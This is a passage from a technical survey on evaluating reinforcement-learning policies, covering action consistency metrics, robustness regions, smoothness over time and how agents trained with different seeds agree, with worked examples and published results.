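$$\frac{\lVert \pi(s) - \pi(s') \rVert}{d(s,s')},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the states. Lower values mean a more consistent policy, and the smallest number that this ratio never exceeds is the policy's Lipschitz constant. The ratio depends on the units, so measuring positions in centimetres instead of metres makes it 100 times smaller.

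An average of these ratios can be misleading, as a toy task in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) shows. The agent sees how far it is from a goal and chooses how far to move, so the ideal action equals the state and the ratio is 1 everywhere. The trained agents instead learned something close to a switch between two extreme actions. For a perfect switch, the ratio would be zero for most pairs of nearby states and very large for pairs that straddle the goal, where the agent spends its time once it has arrived.

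### Which states count as similar

The simplest choice is to treat all states whose raw inputs lie within some radius as similar, but this works badly for images. In a black frame of 80 by 80 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, moving a four-pixel white ball to the other side of the screen changes eight pixels by 1 each, which gives a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$. Brightening the whole frame by 0.05 gives a distance of 4, although nothing in the game has changed. Using the largest change in any one pixel as the distance reverses the order, with 1 for the ball and 0.05 for the brightness.

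With named features, the tester can measure differences in meaningful units, such as one unit of distance to an obstacle or one change of colour. However, no general rule determines how many units of speed should count as much as a change of colour.

States that are far apart by either measure can still call for matching decisions because the task is symmetric. Software testers call a rule of this kind a metamorphic relation. It specifies how a program's outputs should be related when its inputs are, which is useful if nobody knows the correct output for either input. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing policies, defines it for a program $P$ and inputs $x$ and $y$ as

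$$r_i(x,y) \implies r_o(P(x),P(y)),$$

where $r_i$ relates the inputs and $r_o$ the outputs. For example, a program that adds two numbers should give the same result for $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a test of driving networks in which researchers changed the weather in the images and checked that the output stayed the same.

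The matching decision is not always the same action. In Cart Pole, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes its symmetry with two functions, $f(s) = -s$ for the state and $g(a) = -a$ for the action. A policy that respects the symmetry satisfies

$$\pi(f(s)) = g(\pi(s)).$$

If the pole leans left instead of right, the agent should push the other way. A tester who required the same action in both states would count a correct policy as wrong.

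A further option is to call two states similar if they lead to similar futures. Bisimulation metrics do this with rewards. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the idea to model checking, the automatic verification of hardware and software. In the version for a fixed policy $\pi$, the distance between states $x$ and $y$ is

$$d_\pi(x,y) = \left|R^\pi(x) - R^\pi(y)\right| + \gamma\, W_1(d_\pi)\big(P^\pi(\cdot \mid x), P^\pi(\cdot \mid y)\big).$$

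Here $R^\pi$ is the expected reward for the next step and $P^\pi$ is the distribution of the next state. $W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, is the minimum average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If each state has only one possible successor, $W_1$ is the distance between the two successors. The definition is recursive, so differences further in the future also count, but the discount factor $\gamma$ gives them less weight.

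Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, object that rewards can be a poor guide to behaviour. Two states can call for the same actions but give different rewards, or give the same rewards but call for different actions. Their policy similarity metric therefore replaces the difference in rewards with a difference between the actions of the optimal policy $\pi^*$:

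$$d^*(x,y) = \mathrm{DIST}\big(\pi^*(x), \pi^*(y)\big) + \gamma\, W_1(d^*)\big(P^{\pi^*}(\cdot \mid x), P^{\pi^*}(\cdot \mid y)\big).$$

For discrete actions, DIST is the total variation distance. Suppose each state has one successor, and the optimal actions from two states differ only at the step two steps ahead. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the distance between the two states is $0.9^2 \times 1 = 0.81$.

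Agarwal and colleagues tested both metrics on a task in which an agent moves right and must jump over an obstacle at exactly the right moment. The obstacle can be in 26 places and the floor at 11 heights, which makes 286 versions. The reward-based metric matched states that were equally far from the start, even when the agent should jump in one and not in the other. The policy similarity metric matched states that were equally far from the obstacle.

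The researchers then trained agents on 18 versions and tested them on the other 268. When the training versions were spread widely, agents trained on randomly altered images solved 50.7% of the new versions. Training the network to represent similar states alike raised this to 87.0% when the policy similarity metric defined similarity, but lowered it to 41.4% when bisimulation did. These figures concern training, but they show how much can depend on the definition of similarity.

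The metric also bounds the error when an agent facing a new state copies the optimal action from the most similar known state. The discounted total of the agent's deviations from the optimal policy is at most $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ times the distance $d^*$ between the starting state and its match. A distance of zero therefore guarantees that the copied policy is optimal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, however, the factor is 199 and the total can never exceed 100, so the bound is informative only for distances below about 0.5.

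### When the policy defines its own similar states

A behavioural distance can make a consistency test circular. Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*, define the distance between two states as the distance between the actions that the policy takes in them:

$$d_s(s',s) = d_a\big(\pi(s'), \pi(s)\big).$$

They use it to analyse how a policy responds to small changes, and it works well for that. It would be useless as the definition of "similar" in a consistency test, because every policy takes similar actions in states that are similar by this definition. For example, the car that brakes for red signs would pass the test. At distance 3 and speed 1, it brakes at a red sign and drives on at a blue one, so the two states would count as far apart and the test would never compare them.

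The policy similarity metric avoids this circularity as long as $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. But optimal policies are rarely available, and Agarwal and colleagues used learned policies instead for their robot-control tasks. If a tester used the policy under test as $\pi^*$, the definition would be circular again. Using another trained agent as the reference helps, although an agent trained in the same way may have the same flaw.

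Bisimulation under the tested policy is less obviously circular, since actions do not appear in its formula. But the rewards and next states depend on the policy's actions, so changing the policy changes which states count as similar. Two policies are then scored on different sets of state pairs. For a fair comparison, the tester should choose the pairs before looking at either policy.

### The action-matching rate and the CLEVER-Q margin

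One set of pairs that does not depend on the policy's actions consists of a state and a corrupted copy of it. Yang, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference*, corrupt some of an agent's observations during an episode by adding noise, blacking out the input, repeating an old frame, or adding an adversarial change designed to mislead the network. At each of the $T$ steps, they record the action $a_t$ that the agent takes and the action $a_t^*$ that it would have taken with a clean observation. The action-matching rate is the share of steps on which the two agree:

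$$\text{matching rate} = \frac{\text{number of steps on which } a_t \text{ equals } a_t^*}{T}.$$

This is $C(\pi)$ with pairs of clean and corrupted states. It does not ask whether the clean action was any good.

The matching rate depends on how strong the corruption is. Yang and colleagues therefore also estimate how large a change the agent can tolerate before its action might switch, which they call the CLEVER-Q score. Let $a^*$ be the action with the highest Q-value in state $s$. For every other action $a$, the gap is

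$$g_a(s) = Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a).$$

Let $L_a$ be the local Lipschitz constant of the gap, meaning the most that the gap can change per unit change in the state, within a neighbourhood of $s$. The margin is

$$\beta = \min_{a \neq a^*} \frac{g_a(s)}{L_a}.$$

Changing the state by $\beta$ or less shrinks each gap by at most $L_a \beta$, which is no more than $g_a(s)$. No other action can overtake $a^*$, so the policy still chooses $a^*$.

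The car's rule is simple enough to calculate the margin exactly. We treat the sum $2v + [c = \text{red}] - d + 0.5$ as the Q-value of braking minus that of driving on, and we measure a change to the state by adding up the changes in its features. Changing the speed alters the sum the most, by 2 per unit, so $L = 2$. At distance 3 and speed 1 with a blue sign, the sum is $-0.5$ and the margin is $0.5/2 = 0.25$. At distance 5 and speed 0 with a blue sign, the sum is $-4.5$ and the margin is 2.25. The gradient is the same in both states, so a gradient map doesn't show this difference.

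For a neural network, nobody knows $L_a$ exactly. Yang and colleagues estimate the margin with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that infers the largest values of a quantity from a sample. If the sample misses a spot where the gap changes quickly, the estimated margin will be too high, so the score is not a guarantee.

Here are their results in Cart Pole for a standard Q-network. The two CLEVER-Q columns use different distance measures, so they are not comparable with each other.

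| Observations corrupted | Matching rate, noise | CLEVER-Q, noise | Matching rate, adversarial | CLEVER-Q, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.10% | 0.176 | 62.23% | 0.169 |
| 20% | 72.15% | 0.130 | 9.68% | 0.171 |
| 30% | 69.74% | 0.109 | 1.22% | 0.052 |

Yang and colleagues also trained a network called CIQ, which learns to recognise when an observation is corrupted. Throughout, CIQ chose the same action as it would have on the clean observation at least 98.10% of the time, with CLEVER-Q scores between 0.221 and 0.248.

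When the share of adversarial observations rose from 10% to 20%, the standard network's matching rate fell sharply but its margin barely changed. This can happen because the margin concerns the smallest change that might switch the action, while the matching rate depends on the network's actions under a particular corruption, which may be much larger.

The lowest matching rates are hard to explain. An agent's state includes its last $M$ observations, so one corrupted observation can affect several steps, but a state with no corrupted observations always produces a match. If 30% of observations are corrupted independently, a fraction $0.7^M$ of states contain no corruption. For the matching rate to be as low as 1.22%, $M$ would have to be at least 13, which is a long history for Cart Pole, and the action would have to change in almost every state that contains a corrupted observation. The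 difference between the two networks is large enough that it probably holds, but the exact figures may be unreliable.

### Robustness regions in STACHE

CLEVER-Q needs the network's Q-values and a state that can vary continuously. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) instead searches through states one by one, which works for any deterministic policy on discrete features and requires only the policy's action in each state searched.

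They sort features into numerical ones, such as a coordinate, and categorical ones, such as a colour. The distance between two states adds up the differences in the numerical features and the number of categorical features that differ:

$$d(s,s') = \sum_{j \in \text{numerical}} |x_j - x'_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{categorical}} \mathbf{1}\{x_j \neq x'_j\}.$$

Two states are neighbours if their distance is 1. In the Taxi task, a taxi on a five-by-five grid picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. Moving the taxi by two rows and changing the destination gives a distance of 3.

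The robustness region of a state $s_0$ contains every state that can be reached from $s_0$ through a chain of neighbouring states where the policy chooses the same action. It leaves out a state with the same action if every path to that state passes through one with a different action. A minimal counterfactual, of which there may be several, is a state closest to $s_0$ where the policy chooses a different action, so it shows the smallest change to $s_0$ that would alter the decision.

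STACHE finds both with a breadth-first search, which examines all states one step away, then all states two steps away, and so on:

1. Put $s_0$ in a queue.
2. Take the state at the front of the queue and ask the policy for its action.
3. If the action is the same as in $s_0$, add the state to the region and put any neighbours that are new to the search at the back of the queue.
4. If the action is different, record the state as a counterfactual and do not search beyond it.
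5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty, then keep the counterfactuals closest to $s_0$.

The search always finds the nearest change of action, even though it does not continue past any counterfactual. Suppose that the nearest state with a different action is $k$ steps from $s_0$. A shortest route to it changes one feature by one unit at a time. Every earlier state on the route is fewer than $k$ steps from $s_0$, so the policy still takes the original action there, and the search continues along the route until it reaches that nearest state. Because the queue is ordered by distance, the search reaches this state before any state further away. STACHE-Cutoff, a faster version for large problems, uses this fact and stops once it has checked every state at the distance of the first counterfactual.

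The argument depends on counting every combination of feature values as a state, including combinations that never occur. Taxi has 500 combinations, but only 404 can occur in play. A robustness region can therefore contain states that the agent will never reach.

Elashkin and Grumberg applied the method to a Taxi agent at three stages of training. In one state, the taxi is at the passenger's location and should pick the passenger up. The untrained agent tried to drive north into a wall, and its region contained 9 states with no obvious connection. Halfway through training and at the end, the agent picked up the passenger, and the region contained 3 states that differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action, as it should.

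In another state, the taxi has to drive to a passenger elsewhere on the grid. Halfway through training, the agent went the wrong way, and its region contained only that state. By the end of training, it correctly went south, and the region had grown to 125 states covering many combinations of passenger and destination. Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that regions shrink during training for actions that need precision and grow for navigation.

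That is plausible, but they report one state of each kind as evidence. The pickup comparison is also less direct than it looks, because the region of 9 states belonged to a different action, driving north.

MiniGrid is another grid task, in which an agent turns and moves forward to reach a goal in an empty room. For one state, the region in which the agent chose to move forward contained 16 states and formed a corridor towards the goal. For another, the region contained only 2 states, and moving the agent by one cell made it turn instead. Elashkin and Grumberg call this second decision brittle.

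The distance to the nearest counterfactual is a better measure of how stable a particular decision is than the size of the region, which is the same for states in the middle and at the edge. Moving the taxi one cell from its original position was enough to make it go west instead of south, even though its region has 125 states. In the car example, the 15 states in which the car drives on form one region, which includes both distance 3 at speed 1 and distance 5 at speed 0 with a blue sign. The nearest state in which the car brakes is one step from the first and three steps from the second (for instance, at distance 4 and speed 2), which agrees with the margins of 0.25 and 2.25.

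### What the car scores

The car's 36 states form 72 pairs of neighbours, which differ by one unit of distance, one unit of speed, or the colour of the sign. The following table shows how many pairs have the same action in both states under each of four rules: the original rule, one that treats every sign as blue, one that treats every sign as red, and one that always brakes.

| Pairs that differ in | Pairs | Original rule | Every sign as blue | Every sign as red | Always brakes |
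|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 30 | 25 | 24 | 26 | 30 |
| Speed | 24 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 24 |
| Colour | 18 | 15 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| All | 72 | 56 (77.8%) | 58 (80.6%) | 60 (83.3%) | 72 (100%) |

The flaw barely affects the overall score. The original rule agrees in 56 pairs, and removing the colour term, which treats every sign as blue, raises this to 58. But the two rules that ignore colour also differ by 2 pairs, although neither has the flaw. Treating every sign as red makes the car brake earlier, so at speed 2 it brakes at every distance from 0 to 5 and never switches. The overall score therefore depends partly on where the range of distances happens to end.

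Among the colour pairs, the original rule agrees in 15 of 18, and both rules that ignore colour agree in all 18. This result is clear because the tester knows that colour should never change the action, whereas distance and speed sometimes should. Without knowing that the correct score is 100%, a reader could think the original rule's 83.3% was respectable.

If every sign on the road is red, ordinary driving produces no pairs of states that differ only in sign color, so the tester has to create the states with blue signs.

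The car that always brakes gets a perfect consistency score on every row but never moves. *Gimitest* similarly notes that satisfying metamorphic relations is necessary but not sufficient for a program to be correct. Evaluations therefore need to report consistency with return, or with a count of cases in which the action should change and does.

### Faults and needed precision

When a policy acts differently in two similar states, the difference is an error if the same action is right in both, but necessary if the right actions differ. The consistency score is the same in either case, so telling them apart takes some knowledge of the task.

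A feature that is irrelevant in one task, such as colour in the example of the car and the roadside sign, may be essential in another. Agarwal and colleagues made a version of their jumping task in which the agent should jump over red obstacles but strike green ones. Training on images with randomised colours had helped in the original task, but it hurt in this one because it pushed the agent to ignore colour and confuse the two kinds of obstacle.

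Q-values can help when the tester has no list of irrelevant features. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines the action gap as the difference in value between the best action and its closest competitor. If every Q-value is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the best action's estimated value can be too low by at most $\varepsilon$ and a competitor's too high by at most $\varepsilon$, so the agent's choice can change only where the gap is no more than $2\varepsilon$. A slightly inaccurate agent will therefore make its mistakes near the boundaries between actions, where the wrong action is only slightly worse. A switch between actions is more worrying where one action is much better than the rest.

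A large gap next to a switch does not always indicate a problem, though. On a grid, one step can take the taxi from a cell where picking up the passenger is clearly right to one where it is impossible. The best action changes, and the gap can be large in both cells.

The MiniGrid region of 2 states is harder to judge. The room is empty and the goal is diagonally across from the agent, so several routes may be about equally short. Turning instead of moving forward may barely lengthen the route, so the region's small size alone does not prove that the policy is bad there. Elashkin and Grumberg found better evidence of a fault elsewhere in MiniGrid, where the agent would turn into a wall if it faced a different way.

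The most direct check is to make the policy consistent and see whether its return improves. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, using six versions of Pac-Man and five driving environments. They extracted rules from a trained policy, such as "go north if there is a pellet to the north, no wall in the way and a ghost to the west." They then used metamorphic relations to adapt each rule to symmetric situations, such as the same scene rotated, and forced the agent to follow the new rules during play.

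If return goes up, the policy had learned a good decision in one situation but failed to apply it in equivalent ones. Tappler and colleagues found such weaknesses in all eleven environments. If return does not go up, the result is less clear, because the extracted rule may be too crude or the relation may not hold exactly. In Pac-Man, for example, rotating the player's surroundings does not rotate the rest of the maze.

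The same distinction matters when researchers try to train more consistent policies. A common method penalises all sensitivity to the state, which reduces useful reactions as well as faulty ones. Christie and colleagues instead require a policy to react to the same change in the same way in nearby states. If a robot closing the lid of a coffee machine ignores a banana being moved in one state, it should also ignore that movement in a nearby state, but it should still react when the machine moves.

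One method treats a change as irrelevant at a state if, to a first approximation, it leaves the action unchanged, and trains the policy so that groups of states share the same irrelevant changes. On three tasks with a real robot arm, this raised the average success rate from 18% to 57% without extra data. In simulation, penalising sensitivity to all changes often did worse than no penalty. These policies learned from demonstrations rather than rewards, but the same problem arises with both.

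### Smoothness over time

Robotics researchers often care about a related property, whether an agent's actions change gradually from one moment to the next. Rapid changes waste power and wear out motors. Mysore and colleagues distinguish the two properties with separate penalties during training:

$$L_T = \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1}) \rVert, \qquad L_S = \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar s_t) \rVert.$$

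The temporal penalty $L_T$ compares the actions in two consecutive states. The spatial penalty $L_S$ is a form of action consistency because it compares the action in a state with the action in a randomly altered copy of that state, $\bar s_t$. With both penalties, a quadrotor drone used almost 80% less power.

Measures of smoothness over time often leave out the states. Mysore and colleagues split the sequence of actions into frequencies and penalize strong high frequencies. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) used the standard deviation of a simulated car's steering over a race, which was 0.5981 for a neural network and 0.1312 for a short program that imitated it. A low figure shows that the steering varied little, but small random movements would also produce one.

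Verma and colleagues proved that, for one of their programs, two consecutive steering commands differ by less than 0.11 if the car's measured position on the track has changed by less than 0.006 in total over the last few readings. This connects the actions to the states, but only along the car's path.

A policy can be smooth over time and still inconsistent across similar states. As the car with the roadside sign approaches an obstacle at constant speed, it switches from driving on to braking at most once, and the sign keeps its colour throughout. The sequence of actions looks reasonable and doesn't show that a different colour would have changed when the car brakes. A policy can also be consistent across similar states but not smooth over time, because even if it responds gently to every change in the state, its actions will change quickly when the state does.

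Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the relation precise. Let $J$ be the matrix of the policy's sensitivities to each feature, and let $\epsilon$ be the noise in the observations. The speed at which the action changes satisfies

$$\left\lVert \frac{da}{dt} \right\rVert \le \left\lVert J\, \frac{ds}{dt} \right\rVert + \lVert J \rVert \left\lVert \frac{d\epsilon}{dt} \right\rVert .$$

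The first term on the right involves sensitivity only in the direction the state is moving, and a temporal penalty reduces this term. The second involves sensitivity in every direction, because noise can shift the observation in any direction. Low sensitivity in every direction limits both terms, so consistency across states brings smoothness over time as long as the state changes at a limited speed.

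Conversely, a policy whose actions change little over time is also consistent across some similar states. Ahn and colleagues prove this for states that can lead to the same next state. If the policy's actions in two such states are both close to its action in the next state, they must also be close to each other. On average, the squared difference between the two actions is at most twice the squared difference between consecutive actions. Nearby states can often lead to the same next state, so penalising differences between consecutive actions can by itself make a policy more consistent across them. But two states that differ only in whether a sign is red or blue never lead to the same next state if the sign keeps its colour, so the theorem does not cover them.

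Their experiments support the partial effect. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they compared actions in states that led to nearly the same next state. A temporal penalty that grew during training reduced the mean squared difference between those actions from 0.384 to 0.006. Average return over ten training runs was 3,002 with the penalty and 2,658 without it. LipsNet++, a method that limits sensitivity in every direction, made the policy about equally insensitive to noise, but its return was only 1,878. Ahn and colleagues attribute the lower return to the broad constraint, not to the consistency it produced. When they broadened their own penalty in two other tasks by adding noise to the next state, the policies became less sensitive and their return fell.

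## Agreement among agents trained the same way

Action consistency concerns one policy in several similar states. A tester can also compare several policies in the same state. This comparison matters because developers often retrain their agents, and an explanation of the old agent may be false for the new one.

In the roadside sign example, if every sign in training is red, the car could learn either the original rule, which brakes earlier at red signs, or a rule that treats every sign as red, because both earn the same return. At distance 3 and speed 1, "the car braked because the sign was red" is true of the first rule but false of the second, which would have braked at a blue sign too. Which rule the car learns may depend on something incidental, such as the random seed, the number that determines a network's initial weights and other chance events in training.

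The seed can affect an agent's score. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained ten agents per algorithm on each of five Atari games, and the pooled scores of one group of Space Invaders agents formed two separate clusters. Even agents with equal scores can act differently.

*Measuring Interventional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Avery, Kenney and colleagues, 2022) compares the actions of agents trained the same way. The paper calls a training procedure interventionally robust if the agents it produces act similarly in altered states, despite incidental differences in training. In the paper's example, someone infers that a stop sign makes a self-driving car stop. If retrained cars variously stop, drive on or turn right at the same sign, the explanation is not valid for the training procedure in general.

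They alter the states because agents that agree in familiar situations may disagree in unfamiliar ones. The two rules for the car agree in all 18 states with a red sign but disagree in 3 of the 18 with a blue one.

### The interventional robustness score

The score compares $N$ agents in one altered state $s$. The tester samples one action from each agent and works out the share $q_a$ of agents that chose each action $a$. The next step is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much several probability distributions differ. It equals the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies. A single sampled action has an entropy of zero, so only the first part remains:

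$$\mathrm{JSD} = -\sum_a q_a \log_2 q_a .$$

This is 0 if all agents choose the same action and $\log_2 N$ if they all choose different ones. Avery and colleagues divide by $\log_2 N$ and subtract the result from 1, so that higher scores mean more agreement:

$$R(s) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{JSD}}{\log_2 N}.$$

If two of four deterministic agents brake and the other two drive on, each action has a share of one half, so the divergence is 1. Since $\log_2 4 = 2$, the score is $1 - 1/2 = 0.5$. Ten agents that split five to five would score $1 - 1/\log_2 10 \approx 0.70$, so scores are comparable only between groups of the same size.

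Avery and colleagues give the score's range as 0 to 1, but it can reach 0 only if every agent chooses a different action, which is impossible with fewer actions than agents. They scored groups of ten agents. Breakout has four actions in the usual Atari interface, so the most even split is 3, 3, 2 and 2, which gives a minimum score of 0.41. Space Invaders has six actions and a minimum of 0.24. Amidar has ten actions, so its score can reach 0.

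A more useful comparison is the score ten agents would get by choosing at random, which averages about 0.47 in Breakout, 0.35 in Space Invaders and 0.23 in Amidar. In the published results, agents using the Rainbow algorithm had the same scores after very little training.

The score wrongly counts randomness within each stochastic policy as disagreement between policies. Ten identical copies of a policy that chose evenly among four actions would score about 0.47 despite agreeing perfectly. Avery and colleagues repeat the sampling 30 times for stochastic policies and average the scores, which reduces noise but does not correct the error. Comparing the agents' full action probabilities would correct it.

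### Results for eight algorithms

Avery and colleagues trained eleven agents with each of eight algorithms on Space Invaders, Amidar and Breakout. They randomly chose 30 states from the play of one of the eleven and scored the other ten. They chose interventions that a human player could easily cope with, such as removing an enemy, shifting the shields or deleting a column of bricks. They applied 88 interventions in Space Invaders, 70 in Amidar and 39 in Breakout.

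Here are the average scores in the altered states after 10 million frames of training, with the chance levels for comparison:

| Algorithm | Space Invaders | Amidar | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| C51 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Double DQN | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| DQN | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| A2C | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| PPO | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| VQN | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
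| VSARSA | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random choice | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

High return did not imply high agreement. VQN and VSARSA, two basic algorithms, produced the agents that agreed most, but these agents played badly. C51, DQN and Double DQN earned the highest returns in Space Invaders, but their agents agreed less than Rainbow's, which also played fairly well. Rainbow earned the highest return in Amidar, but its agents agreed much less there than in Space Invaders. DQN agents in Space Invaders agreed about as much as agents choosing at random would, so knowing one agent's action would hardly help predict another's. PPO's agreement was close to chance in all three games, but PPO policies are stochastic, so the flaw in the agreement score may explain part of this.

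Agreement did not rise steadily with training either. After 50,000 frames, DQN, Double DQN and C51 all scored at least 0.998 in every game, because agents that had barely learned kept repeating the same default action. By 3 million frames, DQN's score in Space Invaders had dropped to 0.33, and it then ranged from 0.36 to 0.45. Rainbow's score instead rose from chance level to 0.67 at 3 million frames and stayed near there.

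The design limits these comparisons in two ways. The states for each algorithm came from an agent trained with that algorithm, so weak and strong algorithms may have been evaluated in quite different situations. The agents were also trained for 10 million frames, which is little by Atari standards; Blüml and colleagues describe 200 million as common. Fully trained agents might agree more or less than these did.

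### Good play in a narrow range of states

An earlier study from the same laboratory helps explain how agents can play well and still disagree. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) asked how a trained agent handles states outside its usual path. On-policy states are those an agent reaches by following its own policy, and off-policy states are those it could reach by acting differently. Unreachable states are valid game positions that no sequence of actions can reach from the normal start.

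In Amidar, a player walks along the lines of a grid, earns points the first time it crosses each segment, and avoids five enemies. Witty and colleagues built a version of the game in which they could change any of these elements. In one test, they filled in a single segment before play began. This state is unreachable in the original game, which always starts with an empty grid, but it leaves the player slightly closer to finishing the level. The agent's reward fell by a factor of about ten.

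The off-policy states came from letting a person or another agent play the first 100 to 900 steps, or from making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions partway through a game. The unreachable states came from filling or adding segments, removing or shifting enemies, or moving the player's starting point. Filling segments and moving the starting point hurt performance most. In these games, the agent mostly stood still and often died without crossing a single segment. It also overestimated how much reward it would collect in off-policy and unreachable states.

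Witty and colleagues trained new agents directly on each type of change to check whether the altered games were harder. These agents earned 77% of the normal reward with filled segments and 90% with a moved start, which shows that good play was possible. But they earned only 14% with enemies removed, so that condition is a poor benchmark.

Beginning every training game with 50 random actions gave agents more varied experience, and they earned almost twice as much reward as the standard agent in the unreachable states and after human starts. Training for longer raised the reward in the normal game but slightly reduced it in altered ones.

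An agent that always starts from the same position can earn a high return by learning one good route. An agent trained with a different seed may learn a different route, and the reward has little influence on what either agent does off its route. This would explain why good agents disagree in altered states.

In Avery and colleagues' data, DQN agents playing Amidar surprisingly agreed more in altered states (0.58) than in the original ones (0.33). Several of them may have stood still after an intervention, as Witty and colleagues' agent did, which would have raised their agreement because they failed in the same way. Avery and colleagues do not test this, but the possibility is a good reason to report return in the altered states alongside the agreement score.

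Blüml and colleagues later confirmed the drop in performance on a larger scale. They tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 Atari games, and every type of agent did significantly worse overall. One variation moved the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels, much like an intervention that Avery and colleagues used. The overall drop was smallest, at 20%, for agents that extract the objects on the screen and choose actions with a decision tree. These experiments measured scores, so they support Witty and colleagues' result but do not test whether agents agree.

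Lin, Chiu and Wu (2021), in *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization*, group similar screens into shared states and compare how two players act in the states both have visited. They applied this method to 20 agents, five from each of four algorithms, on seven Atari games, and could identify which agent had produced a recording with high accuracy. Agents that differed only in their seed therefore had recognisable habits, even in ordinary play.

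### One strategy through different actions

Agents could carry out the same strategy through different actions. Two taxis heading for the same corner might take the same two streets in a different order, and a score based on single actions would count this as disagreement. Avery and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it implausible, because the strategies could easily differ in subtle ways. They leave the question to future work.

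The objection that agreement scores can count equivalent actions as disagreement is stronger in Atari games than the paper acknowledges. In Breakout, the fire button only launches the ball, so pressing it during play has the same effect as doing nothing. If five of ten agents pressed it and five did nothing, their agreement score would be 0.70 even though they were playing identically.

Other actions have different effects but nearly equal value. In *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) trained agents on Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man and compared their actions on the same recorded states. They found low agreement, which they attribute partly to small differences in value between actions. Suppose one agent estimates 3.1 for left and 3.2 for right, while another estimates the reverse. They choose different actions, although each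 agent's estimates for the two are almost equal.

Rounding the Q-values to multiples of 0.4 turns both estimates into 3.2, so agents that break ties the same way choose the same action. Rounding raised agreement in both games, but in Breakout rounding alone also led to low return, because agents could agree on the wrong action. Rounding combined with regularisation, which keeps the network's weights small, raised agreement with no clear loss of return. At least some of the original disagreement was therefore about choices that had little effect on return.

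In other tasks, agents trained the same way learn clearly different strategies. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robot policies that learned to insert a peg into a hole. With some random seeds, the robot learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it. This worked in simulation but often failed on a real robot, where it required very precise timing.

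In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, changing only the seed, and then offered each agent a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Most still moved through the maze efficiently, but many preferred the line and others the gem. The likely cause is that screens produce yellow by combining red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either colour channel. An agent that relies on green will go to the green line, and one that relies on red will go to the gem. "The agent looks for yellow things" could therefore reasonably explain one agent's behaviour but be wrong for another trained the same way.

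Some differences between agents are too rare to show up in most groups of ten. Of 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A random group of ten would include such an agent about 2% of the time.

A low agreement score therefore doesn't prove that the agents have different strategies. To check, a tester could merge actions that have the same effect, give less weight to near-ties, or compare where the agents end up several seconds later. But an explanation of a single action no longer applies if the retrained agent takes a different action, even if both agents have the same plan.

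### Training for agreement

In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) try to train agents that agree. They measure the average divergence between the action probabilities of two separately trained policies, over the states that such policies visit. As with consistency within one policy, a constant policy would score perfectly, so the evaluation has to include return as well.

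Their method uses policies that choose action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, where a higher temperature $\alpha$ makes the choice more random. If two agents' Q-values in a state differ by at most $\Delta$, setting $\alpha$ to at least $\Delta/\kappa$ limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their policies to $2\kappa$. The difference in Q-values contributes at most $\kappa$, and the difference in the sums that normalize the probabilities contributes at most another $\kappa$. An agent in training has no access to the Q-values of other runs, so the method estimates $\Delta$ from two Q-networks trained within the same run.

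On 18 simulated control tasks, this reduced the divergence about a hundredfold while return stayed about the same. Reducing the divergence further lowered one algorithm's return by about 5% and another's by more than 10%. More random policies automatically have a lower divergence, so Hussing and colleagues also measured the distance between the agents' actions during play, and this fell too. In a running task, three standard agents started with a small hop, a walk and a medium hop, while all three agents trained with the new method started with a wide jump.

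Agents that agree perfectly during normal operation may still disagree elsewhere. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks with different seeds to copy an optimal policy for a taxi that had to complete five jobs. They then used a model checker to examine every state that each policy could reach. Eighty-two of the policies behaved identically and always finished the jobs.

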